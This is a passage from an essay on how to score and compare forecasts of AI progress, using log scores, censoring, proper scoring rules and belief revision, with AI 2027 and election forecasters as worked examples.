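and nobody should accept a plea of bad luck. But suppose a single discovery would bring about all five, and none of them can happen without it. If the discovery has a 10% chance, then so does each milestone, and so do all five together. (The chance can't be higher than that, because all five can't happen unless the first one does.) Nora's forecasts look the same in both cases, and her defence is ten thousand times more plausible in the second.

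In most real cases, the milestones are partly correlated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance that AI progress speeds up sharply next year. If it does, each of five milestones has a 50% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance, independently of the others in either case. Each milestone has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all five happen is about 1 in 190. If they all happen, a critic who adds up the log scores for five separate 10% forecasts gets −11.5. The log score for the joint outcome is −5.3, so the critic has greatly exaggerated the evidence against the forecaster.

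If Nora believes the milestones share this cause, she should raise her forecast for the second from 10% to 42% as soon as the first happens. If she leaves it at 10%, she is treating them as unrelated, and she can't reasonably defend missing them all by saying afterward that they were related.

The number of questions a forecaster has answered can therefore be very misleading. For n questions, each pair of which has correlation ρ, statisticians often use an effective number of independent questions:

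effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In Nora's example ρ is about 0.36, so her five questions count as about two independent ones. A hundred such questions would count as only 2.8, and no number of them could count as more than 1/ρ, which is also about 2.8. The fifty state forecasts of 2016 likewise amount to fewer than fifty independent tests. BuzzFeed News found that even the best forecasters of 2016 had worse Brier scores than any of the high-profile forecasters of 2012, an election with far fewer surprises.

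The outcomes of AI forecasts share a cause, the overall pace of progress. A better training method or a larger supply of chips can raise scores in maths, programming and computer use within the same few months. Forecasters' beliefs are connected too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. In their model for *Timelines Forecast*, the timeline supplement to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) add up the months AI needs to overcome several remaining difficulties, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback, and assume that if one takes longer than expected, the others probably will too.

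A forecaster who overestimates ten benchmarks in one year may have made only one mistake, about the pace of progress that year. Likewise, someone who gets all ten right may have made only one correct judgment. To learn more about either forecaster, we would need questions from different years, and some on subjects, such as regulation, that depend less on how fast AI improves.

### Choosing the forecaster who was right

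Luck can also make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose 200 people guess the answers to six unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of being right. On average, one person in 64 will get all six right, so we should expect about three perfect records, with a 96% chance of at least one. None of these records would be evidence of skill. In a class on forecasting that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock says the best forecasters recognize that somebody was bound to win.

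A possible example comes from Political Wire's *Ranking the Election Forecasts* (2014), which reports Brier scores for seven forecasters of that year's elections. Daily Kos came first with 0.024 and the Princeton Election Consortium last with 0.043. Two years later, Daily Kos had one of the two worst state-level scores in BuzzFeed News's ranking. Its modellers may have been skilful in 2014 and made a new mistake in 2016, but one election was not enough to identify the best of seven forecasters, because all the races in an election share much of the same polling error.

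The same question arises about Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. People took that scenario seriously partly because an earlier one, which he wrote in August 2021, had held up well. *AI 2027* credits him with predicting, among other things, $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and the rise of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also acknowledges that he got many things wrong. To judge how much of his success was luck, we would need to know how many people wrote similar scenarios in 2021. If hundreds had, one of the scenarios would probably have looked accurate by chance. There seem to have been very few, and export controls depended on politics as well as on the pace of AI, so luck alone is a weak explanation. Still, this is only one scenario, checked against one course of events,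 and the people praising it include his co-authors.

### The price of a wide forecast

A forecaster can avoid embarrassment by spreading her probability so thinly that no outcome counts as a miss. Suppose Vera gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2126, and Hugo gives it a 10% chance in each year from 2027 to 2036.

| AGI arrives in | Vera's log score | Hugo's log score |
|---|---|---|
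| 2031 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 2050 | −4.6 | minus infinity |

Vera gets the same score whenever AGI arrives before 2127. Her forecast has no tail, so she never needs to defend a miss as a tail outcome. But if AGI arrives within the next ten years, the evidence will favour Hugo's forecast over hers by 10 to 1, and she will have told governments that the chance of this was only 10%.

Hugo's mistake is to leave nothing for later years. If he instead gives 90% to the first decade and spreads the other 10% over the remaining ninety years, he has 9% on each early year and about 0.11% on each later one. The probability he gave to the year AGI arrives is then nine times Vera's if that year falls in the first decade, and one ninth of hers if it falls later in the century. His expected log score is better than hers if the true chance of AGI in the first decade is above 50%. A narrow forecast is therefore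 a bet that the forecaster knows something about the timing, and without that knowledge a wide forecast is the better choice.

In the *AI 2027* supplement, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2040, and Lifland's runs from 2026 to some time after 2050. If no such system exists at the end of 2040, Jurkovic will have to say that something with a 10% chance happened, while Lifland will still be inside his interval.

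Lifland originally ended his interval at 2050, then changed the end to "after 2050" four days after publication. The change was harmless because nothing had happened in those four days to test the forecast, and the supplement marks the edit. But a forecaster who widened an interval after a miss without disclosing it could never be shown wrong.

### "Off on timing" and "almost happened"

Tetlock spent almost twenty years recording experts' predictions about politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's *21 Expert Political judgment*, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep it or gain it at the next election. This gave Tetlock a probability for each outcome, which the experts could not revise later.

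Tetlock began with specialists on the Soviet Union because of what he had seen in the 1980s. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that nobody had come close to predicting Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives had a plausible explanation, that American pressure had forced the Soviet leaders to change, and so did liberals, who said that the Soviet economy had been failing and the leaders knew it.

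Tetlock then checked whether experts who were wrong changed their minds as much as they should. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, his benchmark was Bayes' theorem, the same rule used to lower the reader's trust in Nora from 80% to 40%. Experts whose predictions failed generally changed their minds less than the theorem required. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate arguments against them. Journalists prefer to quote hedgehogs because they sound more decisive, so the public often hears most from the experts least willing to admit a mistake.

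Experts protected their theories with several excuses. One was the tail defence, in which they attributed a miss to bad luck. Two others matter just as much for AI.

The first defence is that the forecast was only "off on timing" and the event will still happen later. A historian who said in 1980 that the Soviet Union would collapse within five years could reasonably defend himself this way, because he had also said that it would collapse, which most people doubted. This defence is much weaker for an AI timeline forecaster. If she says AGI will arrive by 2030 and it arrives in 2036, she was wrong about the only thing she forecast. She may reasonably want some credit for a near miss, and she can get it by asking in advance for a score such as the CRPS, which penalises her less for a date that is close, but asking for it afterwards amounts to changing the rules.

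The second defense is that the forecast almost came true. Winston Churchill insisted that his Gallipoli campaign had nearly succeeded, and some historians agree with him, so the defense isn't always empty. But people tend to use it selectively. A forecaster who wants credit for predictions that almost came true should also give up some credit for correct predictions that almost failed. She should also have said beforehand what would count as "almost". An AI that does 85% of a job may be one year or twenty years from doing all of it, and after a miss, forecasters are tempted to assume it is one year.

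### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has become the standard example of a forecast whose authors, critics say, excuse its failure. To judge this criticism, we need to know what the authors said when they published the forecast in April 2025.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | none in the supplement |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | none in the supplement |
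| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic (supplement only) | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company (supplement only) | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The two AGI medians come from AI Futures Project's later history of its forecasts. The other figures come from the supplement, which has no separate figures for the other three authors, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland told Filan (2026), on episode *50* of the podcast AXRP, that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

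So nobody in the table had a median of 2027. Early in 2026, however, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The headline also got the story wrong. In the story, AI becomes superhuman in 2027 but does not wipe out humanity until 2030, and then in only one of the two endings. AI Futures Project replied that the authors had never been confident of 2027. They wrote to each publication, and the only one that answered denied any error.

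This reply differs from the tail defence, in which a forecaster admits that an unlikely thing happened. The reply in defence of *AI 2027* was that a 2027 without AGI would not be unlikely. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 supports this, because it means he gave at least a 50% chance to AGI not arriving before then. If it doesn't, no rival can beat him by more than 2 to 1 on that outcome, however sceptical the rival was. The articles also appeared before 2027 had begun.

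The authors distinguished the most likely year from the median before the criticism started, in the supplement published with the scenario. Soon afterwards, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also said that "Mode ≠ Median" and that, as far as its author knew, none of the people involved expected things to go so fast.

But the authors did a lot to cause the misunderstanding. They put the year in the title and called the scenario their "best guess". They also wrote that AIs would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, and that this was "roughly our median guess". In context, they seem to have been estimating how long that change would take once it began, but a reader could easily have taken it as a date. Until November 2025, seven months after publication, the front page did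 not explain that 2027 was only the most likely year. Lifland told Filan that the title was one reason people focused on the year more than the team had expected, and that changing the scenario's dates would have been a lot of work.

The title could also bring the authors more credit than they have earned. If AGI arrives in 2027, many people will remember *AI 2027* as the forecast that named the year, and few will remember the medians of 2028 and 2031. The authors could fairly claim credit only for the probability they gave to 2027, and critics can fairly hold them only to that probability if AGI doesn't arrive that year.

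The details of the scenario need similar care. A story specific enough to be interesting will be wrong somewhere, and Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop. Even choosing the likeliest event at each step doesn't make a story typical. He gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who always picks the likeliest option will leave it out every month, though over three years there is a 67% chance of at least one such event. It would therefore be unfair to score a scenario as though its authors expected every detail. But if they can call any failed detail an unlikely one, only the details with published probabilities are worth checking. (On overall pace, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality has moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario.)

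Some mistakes also have nothing to do with luck. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the code behind one of their April models. The bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder and changed the model's median date by about nine months. This counts against the model whatever happens in 2027. If a superhuman coder arrives that year, the model's forecast will have been closer partly because of the bug.

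### When the sceptic is wrong

People who expect slow progress also miss, and the same rules should apply to them. FutureSearch had the latest dates in the supplement. Schwarz explained the company's disagreement in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* when the scenario came out. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that the scenario had "felt farfetched" at the time but that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close to our reality". The company said it was updating its forecasts and did not blame bad luck. But it attached no number to "farfetched", so nobody can score the mistake.

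The early end of FutureSearch's interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder is 2027, so its forecasters gave roughly a 10% chance of one arriving by then. Jurkovic, with a median of 2028, gave at most a 50% chance of one arriving before that year. If one does arrive in 2027, FutureSearch could use the tail defence just as Nora did, and Jurkovic would lead by up to 5 to 1. If none arrives, FutureSearch will lead, but only by up to 1.8 to 1, because that outcome wouldn't much surprise Jurkovic either. Sceptics about a given year usually make many small gains and an occasional large loss. By the time a sceptic needs the tail defence, she may have been right for years, and those years should count in her favour too.

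In 2021 Lifland thought AI experts were biased towards short timelines, and his median was 2060. The next year, AI did far better than he had expected on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress", and brought his median forward by about ten years.

A sceptic in that position could also excuse the miss by saying that benchmarks don't measure what matters. Epoch AI points out that this can be a serious view. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but think it means little. This is a major difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. For the second group, a high score isn't a miss. But sceptics can't dismiss high scores on these grounds if they cited low scores as evidence a year earlier.

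### When the defence is legitimate

This defence first requires that the forecaster published a probability before the outcome. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year, but notes that it is hard to tell how probable Anthropic thought it was. Some statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%, and others are less clear. If the date passes without such AI, Anthropic could say it had meant only 30%, and nobody could prove otherwise. That defence would be worthless, because Anthropic could just as easily claim any other number.

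A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that happened should still record a log score of −2.3 and keep it in her average, where good forecasts on other questions can make up for it. It helps if someone else chooses the scoring rule. In BuzzFeed News' *Here's How We're Going To Grade The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016), the editors announced before they had the results that they would mainly use the Brier score, so no forecaster could later argue for a more lenient rule. If her misses share a cause, a forecaster can ask to count them as fewer misses, but then she has to treat her successes the same way.

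Finally, a scorer has to compare the forecaster with rivals on the same event, because a 10% probability for something that happened looks bad next to a rival's 60% but good next to 1%. This fails when forecasters don't take part. Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate* ranked the 2016 forecasters by their state predictions, but FiveThirtyEight and the Princeton Election Consortium did not supply theirs when asked. The ranking therefore left out the best and the worst forecasts in the table above.

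AI forecasters have occasionally made forecasts that can be scored against each other. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated in late 2023 when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Kokotajlo's median implies a 50% chance that AI won't be able to do this by late 2027. If it can't, Erdil will lead him by at most 2 to 1, since Erdil can't have given that outcome more than 100%. If it can, Erdil will have to argue that an unlikely outcome occurred, and how far he falls behind will depend on the probability he gave to those first four years. If he gave them 5%, for instance, Kokotajlo would lead by 10 to 1.

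## Scoring a forecast before the event has happened

Erdil's median forecast for the automation of remote jobs was 40 years away, so scoring him only after the event may mean waiting until the 2060s. Medical researchers have the same problem. Suppose a five-year study follows 100 cancer patients, and 60 are still alive when it ends. Nobody knows when those 60 will die, but each has lived at least five years, and a doctor who gave such patients a 10% chance of living that long was far too pessimistic. Statisticians call these patients right-censored, because on a timeline their dates of death lie to the right of the last date on record. Until AGI arrives, anyone scoring a forecast of its date has the same kind of incomplete data.

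### Why the unfinished cases have to count

Leaving out the 60 survivors and averaging over only the 40 patients who died would make the disease look much deadlier than it is, because the study could only record deaths that came early.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show how the same mistake misranks forecasters in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated 10,000 products that each break after a random number of months. One forecaster knows a lot about each product and gives the correct probabilities, while another knows just as much but expects every product to break too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had broken. On those products alone, the second forecaster got the better average CRPS, 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better). When they scored all 10,000 products, with a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster did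 better, with 0.23 against 0.28.

A critic who checks only the milestones that have arrived gives an unfair advantage to forecasters who expect every AI milestone early. This mistake is easy to miss when questions have distant deadlines. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, since nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. Likewise, if a scorer in 2030 collects every settled question of the form "Will AI do this by 2040?", nearly all the answers will be yes, and a forecaster who said 100% to everything will look very accurate.

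### The censored log score

The log score needs only a small change to include the unfinished cases. Let c be the date of scoring:

score = ln f(T) if the event happened at a date T no later than c

score = ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened by c

The first line is the ordinary log density score. The second is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened yet. If there were no AGI by the end of 2030, Nora and Ivo would both score ln 0.5, or −0.69. If there were still none by the end of 2045, Nora would score −1.6 and Ivo −3.3, because she gave that outcome 20% and he gave it about 4%.

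*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the observation and then apply a proper score. A forecast in whole years keeps its probability for each year up to the censoring year c, and all the remaining probability, including that of "never", is added together as a single outcome called "not yet". The result is an ordinary forecast over a short list of outcomes.

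It is easy to check that honesty pays. Say a forecaster believes the outcomes on this list have probabilities pᵢ, and she reports rᵢ. By her own lights, lying changes her expected score by

Σ pᵢ ln(rᵢ / pᵢ)

The logarithm of any number x is at most x − 1, so this sum is at most Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Her expected score is therefore highest only when every rᵢ equals pᵢ. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove the same for continuous dates in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*. Their proof also covers studies in which patients leave at different times, provided that a patient's leaving gives no further information about when he will die.

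The guarantee covers only the outcomes on the list. Nora could move the 10% she gives to 2046–2100 into "never", and her score would stay the same until 2046. Taggart and colleagues therefore call such a score strictly *locally* proper. It gives forecasters a reason to be honest about the dates up to c and the total probability of everything later, but no reason to be careful about how they divide that total.

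### Three forecasters and three quiet years

Suppose Pia, Karl and Ruth each think the hazard of AGI (the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) is constant. Pia puts it at 25%, Karl at 10% and Ruth at 2%. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Pia (25%) | Karl (10%) | Ruth (2%) | Likelihood ratio, Ruth against Pia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
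| One year without AGI | 75% | 90% | 98% | 1.3 to 1 for Ruth |
| Two years without AGI | 56% | 81% | 96% | 1.7 to 1 for Ruth |
| Three years without AGI | 42% | 73% | 94% | 2.2 to 1 for Ruth |
| AGI arrives in year four | 10.5% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 5.6 to 1 for Pia |

After three years without the event, Ruth leads Pia by only 2.2 to 1, even though Pia's median fell in the middle of the third year and Ruth's is 34 years away. A reader who began by trusting all three forecasters equally should now give Pia a weight of 20%, Karl 35% and Ruth 45%.

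If AGI then arrives in year four, the order reverses. To get each forecaster's probability for this, multiply the chance of three quiet years by the hazard:

Pia: 0.75³ × 0.25 = 10.5%

Karl: 0.9³ × 0.1 = 7.3%

Ruth: 0.98³ × 0.02 = 1.9%

The same reader should now give Pia 53%, Karl 37% and Ruth 10%. AGI's arrival favours Pia over Ruth by 12.5 to 1, the ratio of their hazards, while each year without it favoured Ruth by only 1.3 to 1. Pia would therefore finish ahead of Ruth if AGI arrived at any time in the first ten years.

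Years without the event are therefore evidence against short timelines, but that evidence builds slowly. Ruth would need twelve such years to lead Pia by 20 to 1. After the same twelve years, she would lead Karl by only 2.8 to 1, even though their medians are nearly three decades apart.

This result follows from how much probability Pia gave to the event taking more than three years, not from leniency towards her. If she had said 95% within three years, the same three quiet years would put her behind Ruth by 19 to 1. The members of Lifland's group gave between 35% and 65% to their event happening before 2028. Even the most confident member gave a 35% chance that it wouldn't, so if 2027 ends without the event or a deliberate slowdown, no rival can lead any member by more than 2.9 to 1. The end of 2027 will therefore not settle the matter unless the event has happened.

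### Adding up the years

A scorer doesn't have to calculate the whole score at once. She can treat each year as a separate question, "Will it happen this year, given that it hasn't yet?", and take the log score of the hazard. For an arrival in year four, Pia's total is

ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln(1 − h₃) + ln h₄

which is the logarithm of the product above.

| | Pia | Karl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
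| Each of the first three years, no AGI | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Year four, AGI arrives | −1.39 | −2.30 | −3.91 |
| Total | −2.25 | −2.62 | −3.97 |

A forecaster can have a running score that is updated every January and does not need correcting when the event happens. The difference between two forecasters' scores is a log likelihood ratio, so Ville's inequality still applies however often a critic checks the scores.

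The yearly probabilities must be conditional. If a critic instead adds up log scores for "by the end of year one", "by the end of year two" and "by the end of year three", the first quiet year counts three times and the second twice. Ruth's lead over Pia after three quiet years would then appear to be 5 to 1, more than double the true figure.

Overlapping questions are fine for a different purpose. The CRPS adds up their Brier scores, and before the event a scorer can simply stop at c:

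cut-off CRPS = ∫₀ᶜ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

Taggart and colleagues show that this, too, is strictly locally proper. It is useful because forecasters often publish only a few "by year t" probabilities, and the Brier scores for those years add up to a ranked probability score that approximates the integral. The approximation can be rough. After three years without the event, Pia's yearly Brier scores add up to 0.59, while the integral is 0.41. Monthly checks would give 0.42.

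| Date of scoring | Pia | Karl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year three, no AGI | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| End of year four, AGI having arrived that year | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| End of year five, same arrival | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.67 |

Lower scores are better, so Karl wins at the end of year four and Pia wins a year later, although nothing has happened in between. The later score includes one more question, "by the end of year five", to which Pia had given a much higher probability than Karl. (The censored log score stays the same after the event, whatever the cut-off.) Taggart and colleagues found a similar reversal among their simulated forecasters. A well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when the cut-off was six months, but lost to him when it was twelve. The forecaster with the most information and the correct probabilities came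 first with both cut-offs. A cut-off therefore can't be expected to hurt the best forecaster, but it can change the order of flawed ones, and it is wise to assume that all AI forecasters are flawed. The scorer should choose the cut-off date before she knows which forecaster it helps.

Many people publish only a median. Taggart and colleagues prove that medians and other quantiles can still be scored at a cut-off date c, by treating every date later than c as if it were c. If the cut-off is the end of 2033 and AGI hasn't arrived, a median at the end of 2030 has a penalty of 1.5, which is half the three-year gap, while medians of 2045 and 2095 both have a penalty of zero. An average date can't be scored this way, because two forecasts can agree on every probability up to c and still have different averages if they differ later. With a score based only on what has happened by c, any given report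 has the same expected score under both forecasts, so the score can't reward both forecasters for reporting their true averages.

### Popular measures that reward the wrong forecast

Medical statisticians have needed such scores for decades, but for much of that time they used measures that nobody had proved to be proper, and several of these turned out to be improper.

The survival-CRPS looks almost the same as the cut-off CRPS. If the patient is still alive at the cut-off, the penalty covers only dates up to then. If he dies earlier, the forecaster is penalized for every later date at which she thought he might still be alive, including dates after the cut-off. Its inventors said in 2020 that it was proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that with a fixed cut-off, a forecaster does best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by then. In one of their examples, a false forecast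 scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9, where lower is better. The censored log score ranked the same two forecasts correctly.

Ruth's case shows how bad the incentive is. With a cut-off after three years, she would receive about 22 years of penalty for what she said about year four and beyond if AGI arrived in year two. She can avoid all of it by announcing that AGI is certain by the end of year three. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the announcement adds nothing to her penalty, which stops at the cut-off. So a sceptic who thinks the chance of AGI within three years is 6% would have a reason to predict it with complete confidence.

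The concordance index, another popular measure, measures only whether the patients whom a model placed at higher risk died sooner. Rindt and colleagues built a false forecast that scored 0.75 on a version of this index, where higher is better, while the true forecast scored 0.54. *Position: Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models* (2025) argues against relying on the index. Applied to AI, such an index would give a perfect score to someone who put ten milestones in the right order but dated each one thirty years too late.

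A third measure adapts the Brier score to studies that patients leave at different times. It gives extra weight to the patients who remain, so that they stand in for those who left. Rindt and colleagues found that the usual version can fail if some kinds of patient leave sooner than others. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found a second fault, which matters for anyone who thinks AGI may never come. Suppose 30% of patients will never have the event, and independently 20% would never leave the study, so that 6% have neither date. These people drop out of the calculation. If at some date half the patients are free of the event and half would not yet have left, their formula gives

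(0.5 − 0.06/0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.06/0.5) = 0.43

as the forecast with the best expected score, when the truth is 0.5. The censored log score can go wrong for the same reason, although it held up better in their simulations. Zobolas and colleagues mention studies that end on a fixed date as a place where the fault may appear. By their own formula, however, it disappears if every case has a last date of observation. A scorer of AI forecasts can make sure of that by giving every open question the score for "not yet".

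Weights are also unnecessary when the closing dates are known. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) recommends using the ordinary Brier score and removing each person from the evaluation after their own closing date. Similarly, someone scoring forecasts in 2026 of what AI will do "within five years" should use only those made by 2021. She should wait until 2029 to score a forecast made in 2024, even if the event has already happened. If she included the forecasts whose events happened early and left out the rest, she would repeat the mistake of scoring only the patients who died.

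Other methods estimate the missing part of the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four standard rules to censored data. It proves that the extended log score is strictly proper and that the others are proper under certain conditions. According to Jonkers and colleagues, some of these extensions need weights that depend on the true distribution of event times. That distribution is unknown, so people may calculate the weights from the forecast they are scoring, which means the forecast partly determines how it is scored. In experiments by Jonkers and colleagues, such scores sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one. The censored log score needs no such weights, and I see little reason to use anything more complicated for a forecast of a single date.

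### "Never" and "if it happens by 2100"

The probability Nora gave to "never" made her ordinary CRPS infinite, but it causes no trouble at a cut-off c, because 1 − F(c) includes it along with the probability of every date after c. Someone who is certain that AGI will never arrive scores ln 1, or zero, after every quiet year, which is the best possible score. But after three quiet years his lead over Pia is only slightly larger than Ruth's, at 2.4 to 1 compared with 2.2 to 1, and if AGI ever arrives he scores minus infinity. However long we wait, we can't show that he was right and that a forecaster who said "in a thousand years" was wrong.

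Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive take more care to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. A scorer who used only the conditional forecast would have to wait for AGI, or for 2100, to find out whether the condition held. Until then, the experts could explain the years without AGI by saying that it might not arrive this century. Multiplying the two probabilities solves this by giving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and an 80% chance of no AGI by then, which can be scored at the end of that year.

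The multiplication also brings out disagreements that the conditional dates hide. Imagine a sceptic who accepts the experts' conditional dates exactly but gives only a 20% chance to AGI before 2100. His chance of AGI by 2039 is 5%, so if that year ends without it, he leads by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If AGI arrives before 2100, whatever the year, they lead him by 4 to 1. The log score separates the two parts:

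ln f(T) = ln P(arrival before 2100) + ln f(T, given arrival before 2100)

The second term is proper by itself, but it can't detect a wrong probability for the condition. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) constructs strictly locally proper rules in the same way, by combining a score for the conditional dates with a score for the probability of the condition. A forecaster who publishes conditional dates should therefore also publish the probability of the condition.

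### When a laboratory pauses

Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much. Suppose the laboratories agree to a long pause in 2028. One option is to score the forecast only up to the day of the pause, just as a medical study might count a patient only up to the day they leave. In medicine, this is fair if patients leave because they have moved to another city. If they leave because they are getting worse, the patients who remain will make the disease look milder than it is.

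A pause in AI is probably more like the second case. Laboratories have the most reason to stop when their systems begin to frighten them, which may well be when AGI is close. Suppose Pia is right that AGI would have a 25% chance of arriving each year if nobody interfered, but the laboratories stop just in time in half of the years when it would have arrived. Of every eight years that begin with neither AGI nor a pause, on average one brings AGI, one brings a pause and six bring neither. A scorer who leaves out the years with a pause will see AGI arrive in one year out of seven. Someone who says 14% will therefore get a better expected score than Pia, even though her 25% is the correct answer to the question they were both asked.

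A different scoring formula won't fix this. Zobolas and colleagues point out that no score is proper in general when the end of observation depends on the event. We also can't measure that dependence afterwards, because we never learn when AGI would have arrived without the pause.

A forecaster can include a long pause in AI development as one of the outcomes, so that laboratories can't cancel her forecast by pausing. For 2028 she might give 20% to AGI arriving first, 10% to a long pause coming first, and 70% to neither. Exactly one of these must happen, and the log score uses the probability she gave it. Medical researchers do the same when a patient may die of either of two diseases. Jonkers and colleagues mention a strictly proper score for such competing risks, which Alberge and colleagues published in 2025. The forecaster must define in advance how long a pause has to last and how many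 companies have to join it. She also has to forecast politics, which AI researchers may do badly.

### When people dispute the arrival

All these scores assume that the scorer knows whether the event has happened. Suppose a company announces AGI in year four and half the experts disagree. Pia leads Ruth by 5.6 to 1 if the announcement counts, but if it doesn't, year four is another quiet year and Ruth leads Pia by 2.9 to 1. The ruling changes the ratio by a factor of 16, a bigger change than another eight quiet years could make, so how AGI is defined can easily matter more than everything else in the record. Until someone with the authority to settle the question does, the honest course is to publish both scores.

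Rulings can also come late and backdate the arrival, as Metaculus's AGI questions allow. If a panel decides in 2031 that AGI arrived in 2029, a scorer who has already counted 2029 and 2030 as quiet years must withdraw both. She can make this less likely by setting c a year or two before the present, which gives most claims time to surface and be debated. The delay would matter little for Pia and Ruth, because a quiet year moves the ratio between them by only 1.3.

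## Judging how forecasters revise their dates

Pia, Karl and Ruth never changed their minds, but real forecasters revise their dates every few months. A critic can examine these revisions long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. They can show that a forecaster overlooked something she already knew, or that she changes her mind more than the evidence warrants, though they can't show whose date is right.

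### Why nobody should be able to predict a revision

Nora gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If she expects to say 80% next summer, she should say 80% now, because her reason for expecting the increase already applies. More exactly, the average of the probabilities she might hold next summer, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, has to equal her probability today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

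Critics can easily forget that the average includes the futures in which AGI arrives. At the end of 2026, Karl, who thinks the hazard is 10% a year, gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. A year later there is a 10% chance that it has arrived, which takes his probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't, which takes it to 61%. The average is still 65%. But as long as AGI doesn't arrive, his probability will fall every year, to 57%, then 52%, and eventually to zero.

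In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) describe the same pattern in an election that a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises an observer's probability that he will win, and a gaffe would cut it to zero. So a steady drift in one direction doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is irrational.

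With many questions, a researcher can check whether forecasters' current probabilities predict how they will next revise them. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models, using questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. If high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is becoming entrenched in its first opinion. If they tend to move back towards the middle, it is overreacting.

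### How far a probability should move

Augenblick and Rabin also worked out how much a rational forecaster should change her mind in total. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in her probability, p. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. They show that her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

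The proof is short. If she moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When her forecast is p, the first bracket on the right is fixed, and she expects q to equal p on average. The right-hand side is therefore zero on average for every revision, and so is the total. Her uncertainty is zero when the question resolves, so the movement she should have expected at the start is p(1 − p).

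A forecaster who starts at 30% should expect her movement, the sum of her squared changes in probability, to be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose her probabilities run 30%, 60%, 30%, 60%, 30%, and then 0% when the event fails to happen. She has made five changes of 0.3, so her movement is 5 × 0.3² = 0.45, more than twice what she should have expected.

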